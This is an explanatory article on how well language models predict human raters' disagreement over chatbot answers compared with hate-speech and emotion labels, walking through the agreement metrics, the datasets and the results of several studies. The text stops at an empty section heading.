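# Is it harder to predict how people rate AI responses than to predict other human labels?

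## What does it mean to simulate a human rater?

Human raters read text and record judgments about it, usually for pay. Language software depends on these judgments. A filter for abusive posts learns from posts that raters have marked as abusive, and a chatbot learns which answers people like from raters' scores. Large language models can now produce such judgments themselves, and many projects use them in place of hired raters. A model that predicts what human raters would say is a simulator.

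Some simulators predict content labels, which are judgments about a text itself, such as whether a post is hateful or which emotion a comment expresses. Others predict response ratings, which are judgments of an AI system's answer to a request, given as a score or a choice between two answers. Testing whether success with content labels carries over to response ratings requires care in defining what the simulator predicts and how to score the prediction.

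### A hateful post and a question about a necklace

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) quotes a post from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech: "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap." Two of the post's three raters called it hate speech and one did not. The raters had one short text and a definition of hate speech (language that dehumanises people, incites violence against them or supports a hateful ideology, among other things), and had to decide yes or no whether the text was hate speech.

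Suppose a rater has to compare two chatbot answers to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other concludes in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as a case where raters disagree about length. Neither answer contains a mistake that would decide the rating, so the rater has to guess what the user wanted and judge how much detail is worth reading. The instructions may not help much. When the AI company Anthropic collected ratings for an early assistant, it mostly let the raters interpret "helpful" as they saw fit (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

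A content label records whether a text has some property, while a response rating records how well a text serves a purpose, and often whether it does so better than another text. People disagree in both examples, so disagreement alone does not distinguish the two kinds of judgment.

### Why developers want simulated raters

The most obvious reason to simulate human raters is that it costs less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents each. They paid $28 to have OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label about 26,000 comments, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. They add that using a model to read hateful material avoids the psychological harm that this work does to people.

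Human ratings of responses can cost much more than synthetic ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-rated pair of answers at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent. The ratio of 130 to 1 is rough, because the human figure is estimated from one earlier project's wage bill and the synthetic figure covers writing the conversation as well as judging it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports only 10 to 70 cents per human-rated pair, which is still at least ten times the synthetic figure.

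Much of the demand comes from the way developers train chatbots. A reward model is a model that learns from human ratings to give any AI response a score. In the usual procedure a chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks one. The reward model then learns to score the picked answer higher, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that earn high scores. The most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

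P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Some reward models instead learn to predict the number a rater would give, such as 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Either way, the reward model is a simulator of response ratings, and its predictions shape another model's behaviour over far more answers than people could read.

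An AI judge does similar work without special training on ratings. It is a general language model prompted with the responses and instructions for scoring or comparing them. Developers use AI judges to produce training data and to determine which of several chatbots is best. Banerjee and colleagues used one judge to choose between synthetic answers, where it voted 32 times on each pair in shuffled order, and a different judge to measure how often the finished chatbots beat a reference answer.

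If both judges share a preference that people lack, the model will learn it from the training data and score higher for it in the evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues checked the evaluating judge against human judgments, but only those of two of the paper's own authors, on 50 comparisons per task.

Other errors come from treating raters who disagree as if they agreed. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often favour one answer about as strongly when raters split as when they agree, and they argue that a chatbot trained on such scores learns to serve one group's preferences. They also found that AI judges consistently picked a winner where people were divided, and so marked down chatbots for declining an unsafe request or asking what the user meant. Wrong content labels also do harm. In the TikTok study, some model set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic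 competition as hostile to immigrants, and a filter built on those labels would catch ordinary political argument.

### Three things a simulator can predict

Suppose five raters read a post. Ada, Ben and Cleo call it hateful; Dan and Eve do not. A simulator could aim at any of three targets:

- The individual target is one named rater's answer. For Dan, that is "not hateful".
- The majority target is the most common answer, "hateful".
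- The distribution target is the share of raters giving each answer: 60% "hateful" and 40% "not hateful".

Success on one target does not guarantee success on another, as three imaginary simulators show.

| Prediction | Majority | Distribution | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A: all five say "hateful" | Right | Off by 40 points | 3 of 5 right |
| Simulator B: 45% say "hateful", no names given | Wrong | Off by 15 points | No prediction |
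| Simulator C: Ada, Dan and Eve say "hateful", Ben and Cleo do not | Right | Exact | 1 of 5 right |

Simulator A would do well in most published evaluations, which score the majority answer, but its output wouldn't show that two in five people objected. Simulator B gets the majority answer wrong but represents the split more accurately than A does. Simulator C gets everything right except which person gave which answer, so it is no use to anyone building a chatbot that adapts to its user.

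The targets work the same way for response ratings, with "prefers the short answer" in place of "hateful". Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measure the distribution target as the average gap between the predicted share and the true one. They also use a looser measure, which tests only whether the simulator can tell contested items from clear ones. It is based on the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters saying yes. In the example, p is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. A prediction of 0.4 has the same variance, so a simulator can correctly identify an item as contested while predicting the wrong majority.

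Experiments also show the difference between targets. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people ranked four chatbots, and the model GPT-4o played the part of each person. When the rankings were pooled across everyone, the simulated and human results were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99, although four chatbots are few points for a correlation. The simulator identified a given person's favourite only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own answers are not perfectly consistent either, which limits how well any simulator could score.

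### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to score a simulator against a human rater, or to compare two raters, is to count how often they give the same answer. This raw agreement misleads when one answer is rare. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes a training set of 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 (about 8%) carry the hate label. Suppose two raters read 100 such posts and each marks 8 as hateful, but they have only 4 of those posts in common. They agree on those 4 and on the 88 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 92%. But they agree on only a third of the 12 posts that at least one of them marked as hateful.

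Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach if each handed out the same number of labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each label 8% of posts "hateful", by chance they would both say "hateful" on 0.08 × 0.08 of the posts and "not hateful" on 0.92 × 0.92, a total of 0.853. If they actually agree on 92% of the posts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the same raters compared pairs of chatbot answers and each picked the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement would be only 0.5, and 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

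A simulator that never marks anything as hateful would also match either rater on 92 posts out of 100, but its kappa would be 0. Emotion labels can be even rarer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count "fear" in 1.6% of labels in one dataset, so a simulator that never predicted fear would be right more than 98% of the time. Comparing raw accuracy on hate speech with raw accuracy on helpfulness therefore makes the hate-speech simulator look better than it is.

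Raw agreement and kappa can rank pairs of raters in opposite orders. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, the two human raters agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, while two AI judges agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The judges' kappa was lower because their verdicts were more lopsided, which made agreement by chance more likely. The figures imply chance agreement of roughly 71% for the judges and 52% for the humans.

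Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists a set of chatbot comparisons with three possible verdicts, where 66% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. For the summaries that Banerjee and colleagues tested, 66% agreement between the two AI judges gives a kappa of 0.30.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between raters more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some skip items, and its values can be read like kappa's. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.25 for hate speech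 on Gab, while Hakimi and colleagues measured 0.43 to 0.49 on their TikTok comments.

None of these measures is perfect for comparing datasets. When a label is rare, a single item can change kappa a lot. If the two imaginary raters had agreed that 5 posts were hateful instead of 4, kappa would have risen from 0.46 to 0.59.

### The datasets

Two collections of content labels recur in this research. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of 27,665 posts, each labeled for hate speech by at least three raters from a pool of 18. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Three or five raters labeled each comment, choosing among 27 emotions or "neutral".

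The collections of response ratings differ more from one another. For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, workers chatted with a model and, at each step, picked the more helpful of two responses in one task and the more harmful in the other. The data have no stable identifiers for raters, so researchers can't use them to test predictions about a particular person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was built for that purpose and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries, rated answers from 21 models on a slider recorded as 1 to 100.

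MultiPref has four raters for each of its 10,461 pairs of answers. Two are ordinary crowdworkers and two hold a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Each rater chooses the better answer or declares a tie, and marks any preference as clear or slight.

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three raters separately scored each answer on five-point scales, which the files store as 0 to 4 and other papers write as 1 to 5. Most later work uses the helpfulness score. The raters also scored verbosity and complexity, which are close to content labels because they describe the text more than its worth to the user. The standard release omits the answers on which raters disagreed most, but Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ratings with those answers included. Ni and colleagues tested the same language models on HelpSteer2,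 the Gab Hate Corpus and GoEmotions, which allows a direct comparison between ratings of AI answers and content labels.

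## Do the same models do worse on helpfulness ratings than on hate speech and emotion?

The models are worse at predicting how much raters will disagree about the helpfulness of chatbot answers than about hate speech. Ni and colleagues gave the same ten language models all three tasks, and the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about half as high for chatbot answers as for the hate speech task, which used posts from Gab. The results for emotion are less clear. Disagreement is harder to predict for one kind of emotion label than for helpfulness and easier for two others, and some measures show no gap. The comparison also favours hate speech because the label is rare, and a model that can detect a rare label will predict much of the disagreement without any further skill.

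### The experiment

Ni and colleagues turned each task into questions with two possible answers. For the Gab posts, they asked whether the post is hate speech. For the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, they asked three questions: whether the comment expresses a positive emotion, whether it expresses a negative one, and whether it expresses an ambiguous one such as surprise or confusion. For HelpSteer2, they asked which of two chatbot responses is better.

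Ni and colleagues therefore seem not to use the five-point helpfulness scores. Their helpfulness data appear to come from a later release, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters there compared two answers and chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3). They could reject both answers as invalid but could not rate them as equally good. Ni and colleagues do not state how they reduced six options to two. The obvious way is to record which answer the rater preferred and ignore how strongly.

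They used only items with at least four raters, since with three raters a single wrong click can look like a real difference of opinion. That left 3,330 Gab posts, 20,014 Reddit comments and 2,467 pairs of chatbot answers. For each question they drew an ordinary sample of 1,000 random items and a divided sample of 200 items. In each divided item, the minority had at least two raters and made up between a third and a half of the item's raters.

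The ten models come in five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Five are ordinary chat models, the largest of which is DeepSeek-V3. The other five are the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it. Ni and colleagues gave each model the original labelling guidelines and a reminder that people might disagree, and asked what share of raters would say yes. They also tried asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking for the share directly predicted the true share better in 92.5% of 120 comparisons, so the results below use that method unless otherwise stated.

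For comparison, they trained two small models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the share from human labels. Both are encoders, which turn text into numbers for classification and do not write text. Their training sets had 2,000 items per task for hate speech and emotion but only 1,250 for helpfulness.

### Two ways to score a predicted split

The two measures that Ni and colleagues use, mentioned earlier, are called VarCorr and DistAlign. If p is the true share of raters who said yes to an item and p̂ is the predicted share, then:

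VarCorr = the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)

DistAlign = the average, across items, of |p − p̂|

A VarCorr of 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no relation. DistAlign is an error, so lower is better. The two can give opposite verdicts, as two imaginary simulators show on three posts:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | VarCorr | DistAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
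| Raters who said "hateful" | 0% | 25% | 50% | | |
| Simulator D | 100% | 75% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Simulator E | 30% | 25% | 20% | −0.94 | 0.20 |

Simulator D predicts that everyone will call the first post hateful when nobody does, but its VarCorr is perfect because it gets the order and relative spacing of disagreement across posts right. Simulator E is closer to the true shares but gets the order of disagreement backwards. A developer would prefer D for choosing which contested items to send to human reviewers, and E for estimating how many people object.

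### Which items will raters dispute?

The table gives VarCorr on the ordinary samples. The figures for prompted models are averages over the five sizes, using prompts without example items.

| Question | ModernBERT | DeBERTa | Chat models, direct answer | Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Hate speech | 0.426 | 0.554 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.374 |
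| Positive emotion | 0.277 | 0.336 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.236 |
| Negative emotion | 0.487 | 0.530 | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.331 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.249 | 0.289 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

With 1,000 items, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.03, so the encoders' scores on helpfulness are indistinguishable from zero. Their scores on every content label are far above zero. Prompted models predicted some of the disagreement about helpfulness, but only about half as much as they did for hate speech.

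The encoders' failure is weaker evidence about disagreement than it seems, because they also didn't learn which answer people prefer. They probably predicted close to 50% for almost every pair. When five raters split three to two, the true share is 40% or 60%, so a simulator that always predicts 50% is off by 0.10. On the divided sample, the average error was 0.094 for ModernBERT and 0.109 for DeBERTa. The prompted models' scores show that the answers contain some clues to disagreement, which the encoders missed.

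Hate speech and negative emotion were clearly easier to predict than helpfulness, but this pattern holds poorly for positive and ambiguous emotion. Ambiguous emotion was harder than helpfulness for all three groups of prompted models, and positive emotion was only slightly easier than helpfulness when chat models reasoned step by step.

The gap also depends on the model. With step-by-step reasoning, VarCorr on helpfulness rose from 0.127 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model to 0.230 for DeepSeek-V3. On hate speech it reached 0.399 at 14 billion parameters and then stopped improving. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on helpfulness as on emotion, where it scored 0.233 for positive, 0.246 for negative and 0.183 for ambiguous emotion. This is partly because it did worse on negative emotion than a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.389. The models of different sizes also come from different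 families, so size may not be the cause of these differences. The tested models date from early 2025 or before. Current models are much stronger and would score higher on helpfulness if the trend continued.

Adding examples to the prompt usually improved predictions for hate speech and worsened them for helpfulness. Ni and colleagues added five items with their true shares and compared the results for 15 combinations of model and reasoning method. For hate speech, the examples improved VarCorr and DistAlign in 12 combinations each. For helpfulness, they improved VarCorr in 4 and DistAlign in none. The average error of chat models with step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.203 to 0.182 on hate speech and rose from 0.250 to 0.279 on helpfulness.

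Five examples may simply be too few to show what divides people over chatbot answers, which vary far more in subject than hateful posts do. Ni and colleagues offer no explanation. The harm is not specific to response ratings either, since examples also made predictions of ambiguous emotion worse in 13 of 15 comparisons. (The paper's text names positive emotion as the other task that examples harmed, but its table of results points to ambiguous emotion.)

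### Where helpfulness looks no harder

Other measures give a different ranking. These are averages for chat models with step-by-step reasoning and no examples:

| Question | Majority answer (F1, higher is better) | DistAlign, ordinary sample | DistAlign, divided sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.677 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Hate speech | 0.373 | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Positive emotion | 0.638 | 0.226 | 0.237 |
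| Negative emotion | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.431 | 0.252 | 0.193 |

Helpfulness is the easiest of the five tasks when simulators are scored by F1, which measures how well they predict the majority answer. F1 combines the share of a simulator's "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" items that it finds.

But F1 depends heavily on how common the "yes" answer is. If a fraction s of items are truly "yes", a simulator that answers "yes" every time has an F1 of 2s/(1 + s). In the helpfulness data, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no clear preference in the rest. Leaving out the tasks with no clear preference, always choosing the second answer would give an F1 of about 0.70 if "yes" means the second is better, and always choosing the first would give about 0.64 if "yes"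 means the first is better. The prompted models' averages of 0.68 to 0.72 are little or no better than that. The encoders, at 0.56 and 0.58, did worse than either constant guess.

Always giving the same answer scores much lower on hate speech than on helpfulness. In the Gab training set described earlier, 8% of posts are hateful, so labeling every post "hateful" gives an F1 of 0.15. This benchmark is rough because the share may differ among posts with four or more raters, but the models' F1 of 0.373 on hate speech probably reflects more skill than their 0.677 on helpfulness.

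The divided sample has a similar problem. The true share always lies between one third and two thirds, so a constant guess of 50% is never off by more than 0.167. The average errors for prompted models are all larger than that, on every question. On helpfulness and hate speech, no individual model did better than 0.167 either, at any size or with any prompt. The roughly equal scores therefore show that the models often failed to recognise an even split on all of the tasks, and they are little help in judging which task is harder.

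The ordinary-sample DistAlign scores are more informative. Models predict helpfulness ratings about as well as they predict negative and ambiguous emotion, and they predict hate speech better than any of these. But the rarity of hate speech helps them here too, because raters agree that most Gab posts are harmless, and a low guess for each of those posts is nearly right.

Predicting the majority answer is a different skill from predicting disagreement. Counting a model's repeated answers gave a better F1 than asking it for the share directly in about 72% of comparisons, but was much worse on both disagreement measures. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), a later study of emotion, draws the same contrast.

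### The effect of reasoning training

The R1 models learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the correct one. The model gets a reward if the answer passes. Most questions used in this training have one right answer, whereas reasonable people give different answers to a contested item.

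Ni and colleagues paired each R1 model with a chat model built on the same or a closely related base. On the divided samples, the R1 models predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons. Results on the ordinary samples were mixed, with the R1 models significantly worse on helpfulness and significantly better on positive emotion. The R1 models' average VarCorr was 0.136 on helpfulness, compared with 0.177 for chat models that reasoned step by step, and 0.374 on hate speech, compared with 0.363. Reasoning training seems to widen the gap between helpfulness and hate speech, at least in these models.

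Reasoning itself is probably not the cause. When ordinary chat models reasoned before answering, their predictions improved on both measures, in 64% to 72% of comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer, by replacing their end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", rarely made a significant difference.

To find out what went wrong, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases from the Gab data in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. R1's predictions tended to follow a literal reading of the guidelines, as if all raters would apply them that way. If a post contained no slur or profanity, R1 usually predicted that nobody would call it hateful. V3's explanations more often covered how people with different backgrounds might react. For posts attacking "the left", R1's explanation was that this was not a protected group, while V3's was that readers on the left might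 take offence. V3 predicted more disagreement than R1 in 87.5% of the cases, which makes it more accurate on contested posts but less accurate on clear ones. The researchers saw similar behaviour on positive emotion but did not examine helpfulness this way, so the explanation may not apply to ratings of chatbot answers.

Four or five raters give only a rough picture of how people's answers are distributed. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used questions that 100 people had answered, about whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible. It compared seven reasoning models' predictions before and after reasoning. After reasoning, the predicted distributions were usually slightly closer to the human ones, even in some cases where the top answer became less accurate.

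They then pasted one model's reasoning into another. The choice of reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, so it largely determined which answer the model ranked first. The model reading the text accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in how far the predicted distribution was from the human distribution. Its existing tendencies largely determined how much probability the other answers received.

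This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' result. Training can make a model too decisive, and reasoning can then correct its predicted split slightly. The reasoning may also contain information about disagreement that the final answer leaves out. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that Gemini-3 reasoned for longer on items where people's judgments of likelihood varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. But the pooled answers of all the models tested matched the human distributions less well than other people's answers did.

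### Rare labels make disagreement easier to predict

The quantity p(1 − p) rises as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. When p is near zero for most posts, a post that looks more hateful than average is usually also one that raters dispute more than average. A model can then predict much of the disagreement by spotting possible hate speech.

Suppose 80 out of 100 posts contain no slur, and no rater calls them hateful. The other 20 contain a slur. Raters split evenly on 12 of these and unanimously call the other 8 hateful. A simulator that can only detect slurs predicts that 50% of raters will call each of the 20 posts hateful, and 0% for the rest. Its VarCorr is 0.74, higher than any model in the study achieved, although it cannot tell which of the 20 posts raters disagree on.

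Now suppose a simulator is given 100 pairs of chatbot answers, and most raters prefer the first answer in about half of the pairs. The simulator always identifies the answer most raters prefer and predicts that 80% of raters will choose it. Its predicted variance is 0.16 for every pair, which doesn't distinguish contested pairs from the rest, so it gets no credit on VarCorr. Predicting the majority perfectly is much harder than detecting slurs, but to score well on disagreement, the simulator would also have to predict how evenly raters split on each pair.

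Because p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², its correlation with p is exactly zero when the shares are spread symmetrically around 0.5. The helpfulness shares are nearly symmetric because which answer appears first is mostly arbitrary. The hate speech shares cluster near zero, so the correlation is strongly positive.

Ni and colleagues plot the distribution of shares for all five ordinary samples, but they do not measure how much of VarCorr that distribution explains. The encoders' errors suggest that the skew matters. On divided hate-speech posts, where a guess of 0.5 would be nearly right, the encoders were off by about 0.25. They had probably learned to predict low shares for most posts, including the divided ones.

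Rarity can't explain the whole pattern, though. GoEmotions counts only four of its 27 emotions as ambiguous and twelve as positive, so ambiguous emotion is probably the rarer label, yet every model group had a lower VarCorr on it than on positive emotion. A fairer test would be to select Gab posts so that half were labeled hateful by most of their annotators, and measure VarCorr again. If the score fell to around 0.2, base rates would explain most of the apparent advantage of hate speech.

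### Four raters are too few

Having few raters also lowers VarCorr, possibly more for helpfulness. If 80% of all possible raters prefer one answer, four randomly chosen raters will all agree 41% of the time. The pair then counts as uncontested, and a simulator that correctly predicts the 80–20 split loses credit for it.

How much this matters depends on the mix of items. If half the answer pairs in a set would split the population evenly and half would split it 80–20, even a simulator that predicted every split perfectly would have a VarCorr of only about 0.35 with four raters per pair. If 80% of the posts in a set would strike nobody as hateful and 20% would split the population evenly, a perfect simulator would reach about 0.91 with four raters per post. The scores differ because four raters can usually distinguish the clear posts from the contested ones, while the answer pairs are all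 contested to some degree.

If the real data looked like these two sets, DeepSeek-V3's 0.230 on helpfulness would be about two thirds of the best possible score and its 0.381 on hate speech less than half, which would reverse the ranking of the tasks. These fractions aren't estimates, because the two mixtures are invented. The imaginary answer pairs do fit one real result. Always guessing 50% on them would give an average error of 0.25, and the encoders, which seem to have done roughly that on the real pairs, were off by 0.27. Other mixtures would fit as well. Still, the calculation shows that a VarCorr of 0.2 on one dataset and 0.4 on another needn't mean that the first is harder to simulate.

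Requiring four raters may also skew the sample. Gab posts have 3.13 raters on average, according to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, and only about one in eight has four or more. If the extra raters went mainly to posts that the first three disagreed on, the sample would have a larger share of contested posts than the corpus. The same could be true of HelpSteer2, though perhaps not to the same degree.

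### Other differences between the tasks

The smaller training set for helpfulness is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Training an encoder on 1,250 items instead of 2,000 would probably lower its score, but it seems unlikely to take a correlation from around 0.5 to zero. The prompted models used no training items from any of the datasets and still did much worse on helpfulness than on hate speech.

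Length is a more serious possibility, since a helpfulness item consists of a request and two full answers, while most of the posts and comments are short. Long inputs could have hurt DeBERTa, which was designed for shorter texts, but ModernBERT handles long ones and failed just as completely. Length may also affect the raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six features of texts predict disagreement among human raters, comparing texts from the same research project. Only length had a significant effect, and raters disagreed more on longer texts. This could make helpfulness ratings more contested overall. It should also help simulators, since they could predict more disagreement on longer items. It is unclear which effect is larger.

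Raters have to pick one of two answers even when they find them almost equally good, which probably also makes their choices harder to predict. When Wang and colleagues averaged the ratings for each pair, they found only a slight preference in 33% of cases and no clear preference in another 22%. If the strength of the preference is discarded, two raters with slight but opposite preferences appear to disagree as much as two with strong opposite views. A simulator cannot predict which answer an indifferent rater will pick, although it could in principle learn to recognise pairs that are close.

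## How much do people disagree about AI responses, and about what?

When three to five people compare the same two AI responses, some prefer one and others prefer the other in roughly a quarter to two fifths of pairs. Length, format and ambiguous requests seem to cause many of these disagreements, although the evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence that people disagree. People often agree more about content labels, but that agreement varies so much between datasets that the published figures can't establish that it is generally higher.

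### How often raters split

Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements between raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 using every individual rating. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the researchers subtracted one score from the other and treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a strong one.

They called a pair of answers diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Sharper splits, in which some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, are more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

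Part of that difference may come from how the ratings were collected. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three raters per answer and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Contested answers therefore got more raters, which made strong preferences on both sides more likely.

Weighted kappa, which also accounts for how strongly each rater preferred an answer, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both values are well above chance and far from full agreement.

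### What the splits are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the divergence. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
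| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |

The necklace question from earlier is one of their examples of a split over length. In an example of an ambiguous request, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One answer describes what kind of server it is, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings. In an example of aesthetic taste, a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" and gets two competent imitations.

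How often raters disagree over safety depends on which requests the dataset includes. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. HelpSteer2's raters had instructions to flag unsafe content, and none of its sampled disagreements concerned a refusal on safety grounds. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 100 pairs per dataset. The margin of error on MultiPref's 38% for length would be about 10 points.

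Some disagreement about content labels has a similar source, because raters interpret the labels differently. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on someone's identity, and a fifth mentioned profanity. People who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about how it was toxic, such as whether it was a threat or an insult. A definition of toxicity can rule out some of these interpretations in advance, but it is harder to write a definition that specifies how long an answer about necklaces should be.

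### Taste or carelessness?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. They report that factors such as length, technical level and ambiguous requests influence more than 75% of the disagreements, while errors in a response appear in 14% to 24%. If they are right, a developer who takes the majority vote discards real preferences along with the mistakes.

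The number of splits alone does not support this conclusion. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and each of four raters independently picks the worse one 12% of the time. They would split on 40% of pairs even if their tastes were identical. The conclusion therefore depends on what the researchers saw when they read the pairs.

To check the list, three of them independently labelled the causes of 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when two sets of causes counted as matching only if they were identical. A measure that gives credit for overlapping sets came to 0.68 and 0.62. So the categories are usable, and different readers often identify the same causes in a pair.

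But agreement between readers doesn't establish that they found the real cause. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a reason why raters split will usually find one of these differences, even if one of the raters clicked the wrong button. The researchers applied their list only to diverging pairs. If length differences were as common in pairs that everyone agreed on, the 38% and 44% would be weak evidence of why people split.

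A better test would have readers label a mix of agreed and diverging pairs without knowing which were which. Another would use raters' own written reasons, which Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2's prompts and answers when they asked raters to compare the answers directly.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) supports the taste explanation. Readers compared pairs of AI-written stories, both overall and on several separate qualities. For six of the seven readers, the quality that best matched their overall choice did so with a kappa of between 0.47 and 0.83, and that quality varied between readers. Random clicking would not produce this pattern. But a reader who picked a favourite story and then marked it better on every quality would also appear consistent, so the result is weaker evidence of stable priorities than the kappas suggest.

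Many ratings also seem not to reflect any obvious priority. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers on 21 principles for chatbots, one principle at a time. In some pairs, at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other. People had still chosen the answer that no principle favoured in 28.9% of these pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

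Some of those choices may reflect qualities that the principles leave out, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. However, reward models trained on Anthropic's data went against the principles in 21% to 23% of cases, less often than people did. This suggests that some of the human choices were random, since a model learns little from random errors. The reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF went against the principles in 13% to 18% of cases, which is not clearly different from the rate for people.

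Raters probably disagree because of both taste and carelessness, in unknown proportions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues that developers should preserve disagreement in preference data, acknowledges that telling real differences of view from errors remains a practical problem. Requiring more raters helps less than one might hope. Ni and colleagues, who kept only items with at least four raters, cite an estimate that two raters may be 100 times less likely than one to make a random mistake on the same item. With four raters, that estimate holds only if each errs less than 1% of the time. If each errs 12% of the time, two mistakes on an item are only about five times less likely than one.

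### Reward models miss the splits

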